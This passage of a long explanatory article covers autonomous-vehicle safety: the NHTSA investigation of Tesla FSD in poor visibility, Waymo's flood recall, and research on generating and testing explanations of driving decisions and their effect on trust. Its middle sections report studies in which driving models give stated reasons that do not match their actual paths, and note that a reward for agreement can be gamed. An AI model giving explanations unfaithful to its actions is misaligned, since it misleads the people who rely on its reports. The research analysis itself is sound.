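In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react cannot begin to brake if the alert comes one second before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions where the alert was missing or late. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor that checks consistency over time might have detected that a vehicle had disappeared from the object list, but it could not have detected a vehicle that was never on the list.

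Tesla told the agency that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which implies that it would probably have made no difference to the other six. The update might not have prevented even those three, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver responds to it.

Nine crashes cannot show how often the software fails. The cases overrepresent failures because when FSD warned a driver in time and the driver took over, there was no crash to report. But Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. To estimate a failure rate, NHTSA would need to know how often FSD encountered poor visibility and what it did each time.

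On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles. This is an estimate of how many vehicles have the system, and presumably most have never had a crash of this kind. In the opening notice, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA extends its concern to the updated software as well as the original and lists six more recent incidents for analysis. At that point NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

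On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. In several of them, it asked how long FSD takes to recognise each kind of poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes before it disengages. It also asked which conditions FSD cannot recognise at all, and how far away its cameras can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could use those figures to calculate a safe speed for each condition, as in the example above.

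Other requests concern the balance between missed problems and false alarms. NHTSA asked Tesla for the number of correct and incorrect detections, and for the changes it had made to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Reducing false alarms simply by raising a threshold can cause more missed problems, so the agency also asked what trade-offs Tesla had observed.

It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Tesla could have had a sensible reason, because drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a silent yellow message is easy to miss, especially for a driver looking away from the screen.

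One request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA said it appeared particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection software and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title hints at what Tesla's engineers concluded but is not enough to establish it.

Tesla says the driver remains responsible, and its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. NHTSA doubts that the company's other messages match this. In an earlier letter, Topka (2025), who directs the agency's defect investigations, objected to a feature that appeared to promote FSD to drowsy drivers, because it could encourage them to rely on the system too much. In its July requests, the agency lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to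 someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Musk has said that Tesla turned radar off because its cameras' vision had become so good that radar only added noise, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In April 2025 Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. The technique uses raw sensor readings, which could well help because ordinary image processing can discard detail in very bright areas. It would do much less in thick fog, where little light from a distant object reaches the camera.

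An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The agency does not appear to have announced a final finding by early December 2026, so the defect remains an allegation.

### Waymo and floodwater

Waymo's recall for flooded roads concerns how a car responds to a hazard it has detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater, slowed down and drove in anyway. The water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026). Nobody was hurt.

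Slowing down is a good response to fog because it shortens the distance the car needs to stop. It does much less for a car about to enter deep water, which is dangerous even at 15 km/h. Slowing can help if the car uses the extra time to assess the water and stop at the edge. Depth is hard to judge, however, because cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface. A map of the road's height could help the car estimate depth, as could observing how far the water comes up other vehicles' wheels.

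Four days after the incident, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. According to NHTSA, recall 26E026 covered 3,791 vehicles, all with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system.

Waymo's interim remedy, the weather controls and map changes it had already made, kept its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely, but did not make them stop when they reached a flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May. In its acknowledgment letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026). It does not appear to have announced a completed final remedy since.

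The interim remedy depends on knowing where floods are likely, and it failed within weeks. On 20 May an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo uses National Weather Service flood alerts, among other signals, to prepare its fleet, but Quartz (2026) reported that the roads there flooded before the service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", while Claims Journal reported that it drove into the flooded road and got stuck. Both could be true if the car stopped only after entering the water.

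Cars with passengers had trouble in the same storm. A videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) spent two and a half hours on a normally 20-minute trip because her Waymo got stuck three times. Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

Six months later, some of its cars in San Francisco had the reverse problem. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that on the morning of 18 November a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes other vehicles could still use. The person who filmed it said the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Across town, a passenger wrote that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half, that it had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer reach customer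 support.

There is no direct evidence that Waymo overcorrected after the recall. The recall concerned faster roads, whereas Oak Street is a city street, and the car may have followed a rule that predated the recall. It also had some reason for caution, since firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city that morning. The problem seems to have been where the car stopped. If it had turned off or pulled over before the water, it could have avoided the flood without blocking the lane.

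Waymo suspended its service for the rest of that day. A suspension is a fallback for the whole fleet, and it works best before the cars are stuck in traffic. The following week, Waymo paused Bay Area rides in advance, from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, because of forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause probably caused less disruption than it would have on an ordinary day. It also relied on a good forecast, which Atlanta had not had in May.

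## How a vehicle can explain what it did

A sentence about flooded roads ahead would probably have been enough explanation for the passenger whose Waymo pulled over more than ten times during the San Francisco flooding. An engineer investigating the same trip would want to know which detection or weather alert triggered each stop and why the car kept setting off again.

An accident investigator needs the most detail. Omeiza illustrates this with the "Molly problem", a case described by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. An empty self-driving car hits a girl, Molly, as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. The car's records are the main evidence of what it detected, which road rules it applied and what it did. A plausible explanation that gives the wrong cause could do harm, because no witness can contradict it.

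An investigator may also ask what the company did. Britain's data protection regulator distinguishes between explaining a decision and explaining how people designed and managed the system that made it. For the flooded road in San Antonio, the first explanation would cover why the car drove into the water, and the second how Waymo had tested the car's response to floods.

### What, why, why not and what if

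Omeiza also sorts explanations by the question they answer. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h. Someone is walking towards the crossing, and a parked van hides part of the pavement beside it. The car stops at the line.

| Question | Type of explanation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the car do? | Non-causal | It stopped before the crossing. |
| Why did it stop? | Causal | A pedestrian was about to cross, and drivers must give way there. |
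| Why didn't it just slow down? | Contrastive | The pedestrian would probably have been in its path. |
| What if nobody had been about to cross? | Counterfactual | It would have slowed down because of the van and driven on. |

The last three answers all make causal claims. They can be hard to distinguish from the first, since one of Omeiza's non-causal examples, "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle", clearly gives a reason.

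*Towards Accountability* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) tested which type of explanation helps people most. In the study, 101 people saw drawings of 24 driving scenes, with captions that answered one of the four questions. Each person then took a 30-question multiple-choice quiz, on which guessing would average 7.5. People who read "why not" captions averaged 20.2, compared with 17.8 for "why", 16.1 for "what" and 15.5 for "what if". The type of explanation mattered most in emergencies and collisions. The "why not" group was also best at identifying who had broken a road rule, though its trust in automated vehicles did not rise significantly.

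The contrastive form may not fully explain the quiz results. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" captions spelled out the relevant rule or the meaning of the sign, while the "what if" captions gave only an outcome. People who had just read the rules had an advantage in a quiz about them. The group that had read "why" captions rated its explanations highest, so the explanations people like best may not be the ones that teach them most.

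### From a log to a sentence

The researchers wrote those captions by hand, which is impossible for a fleet on the road. *Towards Accountability* proposes a way to generate explanations from three kinds of information: observations (O), actions (A) and road rules (R). For the car at the crossing, it would work roughly like this:

1. The software turns the object list into a scene graph, a network of objects and the relations between them. One link might connect "pedestrian" to "crossing" with the label "approaching".
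2. It records the car's action, which is "stop".
3. It finds the rule that applies, which is to give way at the crossing.
4. It arranges these in a decision tree. The first branch depends on whether anyone is about to cross. If so, the action is "stop". If not, the next branch depends on whether anything hides the pavement, and leads to "slow down" or "continue".
5. It follows the branch the car took and puts what it finds into a template: "The car [A] because [O] and [R]."

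Following a different branch of the tree produces a contrastive or counterfactual explanation. For example, if nobody were about to cross but the van were still there, the tree would lead to "slow down".

Anyone can check each step of such a tree, but building one by hand for every scene would take too long. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) instead had software learn the trees from data. They first studied three hours of video in which a driving instructor talked through his driving in London. He usually said what he had noticed, then what he planned to do, and he picked out the most relevant object when there were several. He sometimes added what would have happened if he had acted differently. The researchers designed their software to follow the same pattern.

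Researchers trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on labelled video frames. Its inputs were the most important road user in each nearby lane, the traffic light and the car's next planned action, and its output was one of four actions: stop, move, change lane left or change lane right. It was right on 75% of the test frames. Always choosing "move", the most common action in the data, would have been right about a third of the time.

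To explain a prediction, the software selects one representative tree from those that voted for the winning action, and lists the conditions along the path through it. It then estimates how much each input mattered, using a measure called a SHAP value:

φᵢ = (1/N) Σ_S [M(S ∪ {i}) − M(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

Here N is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of the other inputs, M is the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of stopping with no information, 90% with only the pedestrian, 10% with only the van, and 95% with both. Adding the pedestrian raises the chance by 85 percentage points whether or not the van is included, so the pedestrian's SHAP value is 0.85. The van's is 0.05. The software keeps the cause with the largest value and any others with similar values, so it would mention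 only the pedestrian.

To produce a counterfactual, the software finds the nearest endpoint with a different action in the decision tree, goes back to where the two paths split, and reverses the condition there. Engineers can stop the software from changing some inputs, such as the car's plan.

Twenty British drivers rated the software's explanations for 12 short clips. On average, 14 of the 20 rated the explanations of stops as fully correct, but only about two gave that rating to explanations of lane changes to the right. In one example, the software's explanation for a move to the left lane was that the car planned to move to the right lane. The uncertainty score for this explanation was zero, the lowest possible. The score measures how mixed the training examples were at the end of the path through the tree, which has little to do with whether the explanation makes sense.

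That example also suggests a problem with using the next planned action as an input. A plan is a good predictor of what a car will do, but "the car is moving because it plans to move" doesn't explain why it is moving. The 75% may also be too high for a new drive, because Omeiza and colleagues split their data randomly by frame, so nearly identical frames from the same manoeuvre could appear in both the training and test data.

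The forest is also a separate model from whatever drives the car. In a quarter of the test frames, it would have explained an action the car was not taking. Even when it predicts the right action, it may give the wrong reason, such as a red light when the car had stopped for someone in the road.

### Rerunning the planner without the pedestrian

Engineers who have the vehicle's actual planner can directly test a claim about what caused a decision. For example, to test whether a pedestrian caused it, they delete the pedestrian from the saved inputs, run the planner again and check whether its decision changes.

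Suppose the planner at the crossing can continue, slow down or stop, with penalties for lost time of 0, 3 and 6. The pedestrian has a 70% chance of crossing, and if that happens, continuing adds a penalty of 100 and slowing adds 20. Because someone could step out from behind the van, the van adds 8 to continuing and 1 to slowing. The expected penalties are:

| Objects in the scene | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Planner's choice |
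|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and van | 78 | 18 | 6 | Stop |
| Van only | 8 | 4 | 6 | Slow down |
| Pedestrian only | 70 | 17 | 6 | Stop |
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 6 | Continue |

Deleting the pedestrian changes the car's choice from stopping to slowing down, so the pedestrian was a cause of the stop. The car still stops if the van is deleted instead, so an explanation that it stopped because of the van would be false.

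"Why did the car brake at all?" is harder to answer, because either the pedestrian or the van alone would have made the car brake. Deleting only one object at a time would therefore suggest that neither caused the braking. Engineers need to delete objects in combination as well, and an explanation must specify whether it accounts for stopping or for braking of any kind.

They can also vary the numbers. With the van present, slowing down has an expected penalty of 4 + 20p, where p is the chance that the pedestrian crosses. This is less than 6 only if p is below 10%. The prediction model could therefore have been quite inaccurate without changing the decision.

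A rerun can only be as accurate as the saved record. Engineers need the same software version, map and settings, and should first check that rerunning the unaltered log reproduces the vehicle's original choice. Deleting a pedestrian from the log may also leave behind the pedestrian's effect on other road users. If an oncoming car had braked for that person, the log would still show it braking, and the planner might slow down in response.

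This method tests the planner but not perception. If the vehicle misclassified a post as a pedestrian, the rerun would correctly identify the detected pedestrian as the cause of the stop, but an investigator would still need to find out that nobody had been there.

### Driving models that output reasons

An end-to-end network may have no object list from which to delete a pedestrian. Some recent networks, called vision-language-action models, seem to offer an alternative. They take in camera images and output a sentence about what the car should do and why, and then a path.

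Waymo's research model EMMA can describe the important objects and a driving decision before it outputs a path. The British company Wayve developed LINGO-2, which comments on its driving as it goes, and LingoQA, a collection of questions and answers about driving videos. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is the most detailed published account of how to train a model to explain its driving. It argues that earlier collections of driving explanations, including LingoQA, do not tie causes closely enough to actions. Some of their explanations only recommend caution, and some cite sunny weather or events that had not yet happened.

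NVIDIA's labelling method, called Chain of Causation, tries to prevent this. At the crossing, the annotator would first watch the two seconds ending half a second before the car began to brake, and note anything that could matter, such as the pedestrian. They would then watch the next six seconds and choose the car's decision from a fixed list of 15, in this case to yield. Finally, they would write a sentence linking the pedestrian to the decision. This order stops annotators from citing a pedestrian who appeared only after the car had braked.

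People labelled about 10% of the data in this way, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. GPT-5 also graded a sample of the labels with true-or-false questions and agreed with human graders 92% of the time. In this grading, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones.

The labels are still guesses, because neither the annotators nor GPT-5 could know why the driver braked. The model therefore learns to produce reasons that would make sense to someone watching the video.

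Training has three stages. The model first learns to output paths, and then learns from the labelled examples to output a reason followed by a path. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces different outputs and training favours those that score well. The score depends on how good the path is, how well the reasoning agrees with the path, and how good another AI model judges the reasoning to be.

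According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the finished model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that output only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. It produced output in 99 milliseconds and drove successfully on city streets. Reinforcement learning improved the quality of the reasons the model gave by 45% and their agreement with its path by 37%.

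The better driving is evidence that training with reasons helps, but the reason the model outputs on a given drive may not affect what the car does. The training may only have taught the network to pay attention to the right objects. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a faster model could inherit the improvement in driving without its reasons being faithful.

Other researchers doubt that reasoning helps much. Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that the models could still plan well without it. They suggested that the reasoning was a by-product rather than a cause of the planned path. Both results could be right if reasoning helps mainly in difficult cases.

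### Changing the reason to see whether the path changes

A reason generated before the path can still have no effect on it. In Alpamayo-R1, the part of the network that produces the path has access to the images and the car's recent motion as well as the reason, so it could learn to ignore the reason.

A driving model can learn to rely on the car's current motion instead of the camera images, because a car that is already braking will probably keep braking. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners hardly changed their paths when the images were badly corrupted but responded strongly to changes in the car's recorded speed. Such a model might output a sentence about a pedestrian but brake mainly because the car was already slowing down.

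Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested this on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They let each model produce its reason, changed the text, and had the model produce a path from the altered text and the same images. For example, they changed a decision to edge left around a stopped truck into one to edge right.

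Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

Δ = D(altered, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

Here D is the average distance between two paths. To give a sense of scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out all the cameras. The table gives Δ as a percentage of that distance, calculated from their results:

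| Change to the reason | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Text replaced with dots | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision taken from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of text than on its meaning. Telling ORION to do something different had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, since all three changes of decision altered its path, while deleting the text barely altered it.

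Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so 19% of its effect is not necessarily small. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did. That is a large shift for a decision to edge around a truck but a very small one for a decision about whether to stop, because a car that continues at 40 km/h for six seconds travels about 67 metres, while one that brakes steadily to a halt in that time travels about 33.

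A stronger objection to this test is that a safe model should sometimes ignore its own text. If the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should brake even if a researcher has changed the sentence to "the path ahead is clear". The original sentence could still have given the true reason for braking without causing it, because the model may have detected the pedestrian and used that information separately to produce the sentence and the car's path.

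Removing the object from the images avoids this problem and is closer to rerunning the planner without the pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the objects that three of the models had cited, along with their shadows and reflections. They erased 104 to 164 objects per model, then had each model produce a new reason and a new path.

None of the new reasons cited the missing object, but the path did not always match the new reason. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision changed from edging right to edging left, while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not say how common such mismatches were.

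They did count mismatches in unedited scenes. Whenever a model's reason included moving left or right, they checked which side the path ended on:

| Model and test data | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

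The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The measure may be unfair to them because their reasons often concern small sideways movements, which a bend in the road could hide. For example, a car that edges right on a road that bends left can still end up on the left. It is still worrying that the paths following "left" and "right" ended in almost the same place. The typical difference was 1 centimetre for Alpamayo-1.5 and 27 centimetres for Alpamayo-R1, compared with about 7 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

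AutoVLA's reasons usually matched its path, but changing the reasons had little effect on the path. This may be because AutoVLA also receives driving instructions. If the instruction is to turn left, the reason and the path can both follow it without either depending on the other. Agreement between a reason and an action is therefore weak evidence that the reason is faithful.

### Training reasons and actions to agree

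NVIDIA addresses such mismatches by rewarding agreement during training. Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so its poor results do not contradict the 37% improvement NVIDIA reported.

Alpamayo-1.5 had been trained with reinforcement learning, and Manalu and colleagues say that the two models otherwise share the same design. Its path responded more consistently than the other model's to changes in the decision, but it was no better at moving in the direction it had stated. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the connection between decision and path more for some decisions, such as changes of speed, than for others.

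Rewarding agreement also has a more basic weakness, which is that the model can earn the reward by changing either the path to suit the reason or the reason to suit the path. Suppose a model brakes whenever the car ahead brakes, and has learned to add "because the light is red". The stated action matches the path, and the light may well be red most of the time. But the stated reason is false because the model is responding to the car ahead, and it might drive through a red light when there is no car to follow.

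Developers could address this by rewarding the model for responding correctly when an object is removed from a scene. If the model's stated reason for stopping is a pedestrian, erasing the pedestrian should change both the reason and the path, unless something else also requires a stop. Creating enough edited scenes would be expensive, and the model might learn to recognise the editing, as anomaly detectors can learn to recognise pasted objects. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* cites some evidence that a second model, trained as a critic, can make robots' stated reasons more faithful.

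Engineers can also test explanations by planting a known cause in the training data. Omeiza and Kunze list this method, called data staining, among the ways to check faithfulness. For example, engineers could add a small blue square to every training image in which the car brakes, then confirm that the trained model brakes when the square appears on an empty road. If the model's explanation cites a pedestrian instead, it is wrong. Engineers should not trust a model that fails this test to explain a crash, though real causes are rarely so easy to verify.

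An unfaithful reason could still be useful as a warning. NVIDIA suggests that written reasoning would allow safety checks while the car is driving. If the reason says to stop for a pedestrian but the path goes straight over the crossing, a runtime monitor could brake without knowing which of the two is wrong. But the check would have to be much more reliable than the comparison of directions. When Alpamayo-1.5 stated a direction, its path ended on the wrong side 54% of the time, so a monitor using that comparison would raise an alarm in more than half of those cases.

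## What explanations do to people's trust

A passenger usually cannot tell whether a car's stated reason is the real one, so a false reason may be as reassuring as the real one. The claim that explanations build trust can therefore mean either that they simply raise trust or that they bring it closer to how reliable the car is. Kunze, who led the Sense-Assess-eXplain project, told the University of York that explainability is "critical if we are to gain the trust needed" for people to use these vehicles.

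Experiments that measured how explanations affect trust have had mixed results. In a survey of 30 people for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 believed that their trust would improve significantly if a car could explain its actions, but people can be wrong about what would change their minds.

### How researchers measure trust

Most studies use questionnaires. *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025), for example, used the Trust in Automation scale, which covers a system's reliability and predictability, the intentions of its developers, and how readily the person trusts machines in general. Other measures come closer to behaviour, but each has its own weakness:

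| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agreement with statements about the car | Answers may not match behaviour |
| Willingness to ride | Whether people would travel in the car, or do | Price and curiosity matter too |
| Gaze | Where people look and how often they check the road | People also watch the road out of interest |
| Takeovers | Whether and how soon a driver takes control | Passengers in a driverless car have no controls |

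A high questionnaire score does not show that trust is calibrated, because the score says nothing about how reliable the car is. To test calibration, researchers need to compare people's reliance when the system is right with their reliance when it is wrong:

G = P(rely | right) − P(rely | wrong)

Suppose people can accept or override a car's decisions in 1,000 scenes, and the car is right in 900 of them. Without explanations, they accept 70% of the right decisions and 70% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 85% of each. Their trust has risen, but G is still zero, and they now accept 85 wrong decisions instead of 70. Explanations that improved calibration would raise G, for example by leading people to accept 90% of the right decisions and only 30% of the wrong ones.

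### Better understanding without more trust

The Oxford experiment in which "why not" captions produced the best quiz scores also measured trust. Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues (2021) evidently describe the same experiment in *Why Not Explain?* and conclude that causal explanations did not directly improve trust.

Omeiza reports in his thesis that the participants, all living in the UK, rated eight statements about automated vehicles on a five-point scale before and after they saw the drawings. The change in their ratings did not differ significantly between the four caption groups, and it had almost no correlation (0.04) with their quiz scores, which measured how well they understood the scenes. Most ratings fell, and fewer people wanted to travel in automated vehicles afterwards.

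The fall in reported trust does not show that explanations reduce trust, because some of the drawings showed collisions and there was no group without captions for comparison. One statement was also reworded. Before the drawings it began "I currently have confidence in autonomous vehicles", and afterwards it referred to "increased confidence". Someone whose confidence stayed high should agree with the first version and disagree with the second, which would look like a loss of trust.

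The comparison between groups is sounder, because all four groups answered the same questions. But with only about 25 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. It also used drawings, so participants did not feel a real car brake.

### When explanations reveal mistakes

A detailed explanation can reveal that the car has misidentified something. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied how passengers react to this. They gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The car obeyed the road rules and avoided collisions on every ride, and only the quality of its spoken explanations varied.

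On one ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal mistakes. They called both cars and bicycles "vehicles", and traffic lights "traffic signs". The other two rides had specific explanations. According to the 2024 preprint of *A Transparency Paradox?*, one of the 22 explanations on the first of these rides was wrong, calling a car a van. On the second, 12 of 24 were wrong, and the errors included mistaking a green light for one that was switched off.

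| Average result | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Presses of a button for feeling confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Frequent mistakes had a large effect, lowering perceived safety and raising anxiety by about 0.8 standard deviations between the two rides with specific explanations. The level of detail made almost no difference to either (first two columns).

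The result for passengers' wish to take over the driving is less certain. Omeiza and colleagues report a significant difference between the ride with vague explanations and the one with many mistakes, with p = 0.017 after correcting for multiple comparisons. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.) But the ranks they publish give p = 0.017 before the correction and about 0.05 after it, which is borderline.

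An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), concluded that specific explanations made people want to take over. It appears to describe two of the same three rides, so it is not independent support.

Neither where passengers looked nor how fast their eyes moved was significantly related to their anxiety. However, the standard for normal gaze was weak, because it came from the eye movements of one researcher who already knew the routes.

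Whether the extra anxiety was a mistake is debatable. The researchers made sure the errors never affected the driving, so these passengers were in no more danger than before. But a real car that confused pedestrians with cyclists half the time would probably also mispredict their movements, and its passengers would be right to worry.

A company could also use vague explanations to keep passengers calm by hiding a poor perception system. One passenger felt that general words such as "vehicle" showed a better understanding of the surroundings because they were always correct. On average, though, the vague explanations made people feel no safer than specific ones with few mistakes, so a company with a good system would gain little from vagueness.

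### Before or after the action

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a driving simulator built around a real car at the University of Michigan. Each person took four drives. On one drive, the car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, and on another, within a second afterwards. On a third it asked for permission to act, and on a fourth it gave no explanation.

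People trusted the car most when it gave explanations beforehand, significantly more than when it gave none (p = 0.013) or gave them afterwards (p = 0.018). Leaving aside differences between people, the type of drive accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust ratings. But average trust across the "before" and "after" drives was not significantly different from trust in the drive with no explanation (p = 0.48). Anxiety and mental workload did not change significantly.

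People ranked the car that asked for permission above the silent one for trust, but their questionnaire ratings of the two did not differ significantly. They also judged the car that asked for permission to be less intelligent than the one that explained beforehand, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself.

A weakness in the experiment could account for some of the timing effect, because each drive seems to have had its own set of events. In the "before" drive the car slowed down for an oversized vehicle, while in the "after" drive it changed lanes to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly. The second event may be more alarming regardless of when the explanation comes.

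Earlier research found a similar pattern. Du and colleagues cite one study in which spoken announcements of upcoming actions raised trust, and another in which explanations given after a request to take over improved understanding but not trust. But a car can give a seven-second warning only if it has chosen its action at least seven seconds in advance. It can announce a change of route that early, but not an emergency stop for a child who runs into the road.

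### How much a car should say

More information can also distract people. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites evidence that continuous explanations can overload drivers, and that people mainly want explanations in risky situations. In a simulator study with 39 drivers, Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* found that drivers preferred more information but might respond more slowly to hazards when they had it. Designers who rely on drivers' preferences could therefore choose a less safe display.

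Passengers have no hazards to respond to, so the drawback of explanations is mostly annoyance. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) studied 41 people on simulated driverless rides in virtual reality. One version of the car spoke at every event. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. People found the selective version much less intrusive and its choices more appropriate, but their trust in the two did not differ.

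This suggests that a car can leave some things unexplained without losing trust, although a study of 41 people could miss a small loss. The researchers also decided in advance when the car should speak, whereas a real car would have to determine what its passenger was doing and which events mattered.

### Evidence from real cars

Research on real roads gives more support to the claim that explanations raise trust. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used a mixed-reality display to add graphics to the passenger's view in real vehicles. Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort.

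The display had this effect even when it gave no reasons for the car's actions. Passengers may mainly want to know that the car has seen a cyclist, and they can often work out why it slows down. If so, a screen of detected objects, which some cars already have, may provide much of the reassurance that the Oxford researchers hoped to get from causal explanations.

Explanations may matter more when the passenger cannot see the road. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision people, found that timely explanations and consistent behaviour were critical to their confidence. One participant said that blind people already trust others every day, so trusting a driverless car felt less strange to them than it might to a sighted person.

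Explanations can also help drivers who must respond to something unexpected. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) found that explanations designed to make drivers more aware of the situation helped them judge the car's behaviour accurately and increased their trust and acceptance. This result is closer to calibrated trust than a rise in trust alone would be, because the drivers also understood the car better.

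### Trust in a faulty system

None of these experiments shows whether explanations help people recognise when a car is about to make a dangerous mistake. The best evidence on this comes from studies of language models answering questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, as in the example where G stays at zero. In another cited study, people who saw one explanation at a time found unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as faithful ones.

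A passenger can check some of a car's explanations more easily than a reader can check a chatbot's answer. If the explanation for a stop is a red light, the passenger can look up and see that the light is green. But this works only for claims about visible things and only if the passenger is paying attention. A passenger watching a film in the back seat will probably accept any plausible reason. Vision-language-action models, which are trained to produce such reasons, could make this problem worse.

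Designers can also increase trust without meaning to mislead anybody. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to adjust 16 features of a car's display, such as whether to show its planned path and how transparent to make it. After each version, people rated their trust, sense of safety and mental effort, and the algorithm used these ratings to choose the next one.

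The study ran online for three days with 74 people, and ratings improved among those whose displays the algorithm kept adjusting. The details are uncertain because the participants were spread over 11 combinations of conditions, with fewer than seven people in each on average. A bigger problem is that the algorithm was designed to raise trust without measuring how well the car drove, so it could make people trust a bad car as effectively as a good one.

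### Who can use a warning of uncertainty

A car can show how uncertain it is instead of giving reasons. Colley and colleagues describe two such displays that had opposite effects on trust. In one study, a simple symbol with human features increased both trust and awareness. In the other, abstract bars led people to take control sooner but trust the automation less. The second result may be safer, because a driver should trust a car less when it is uncertain.

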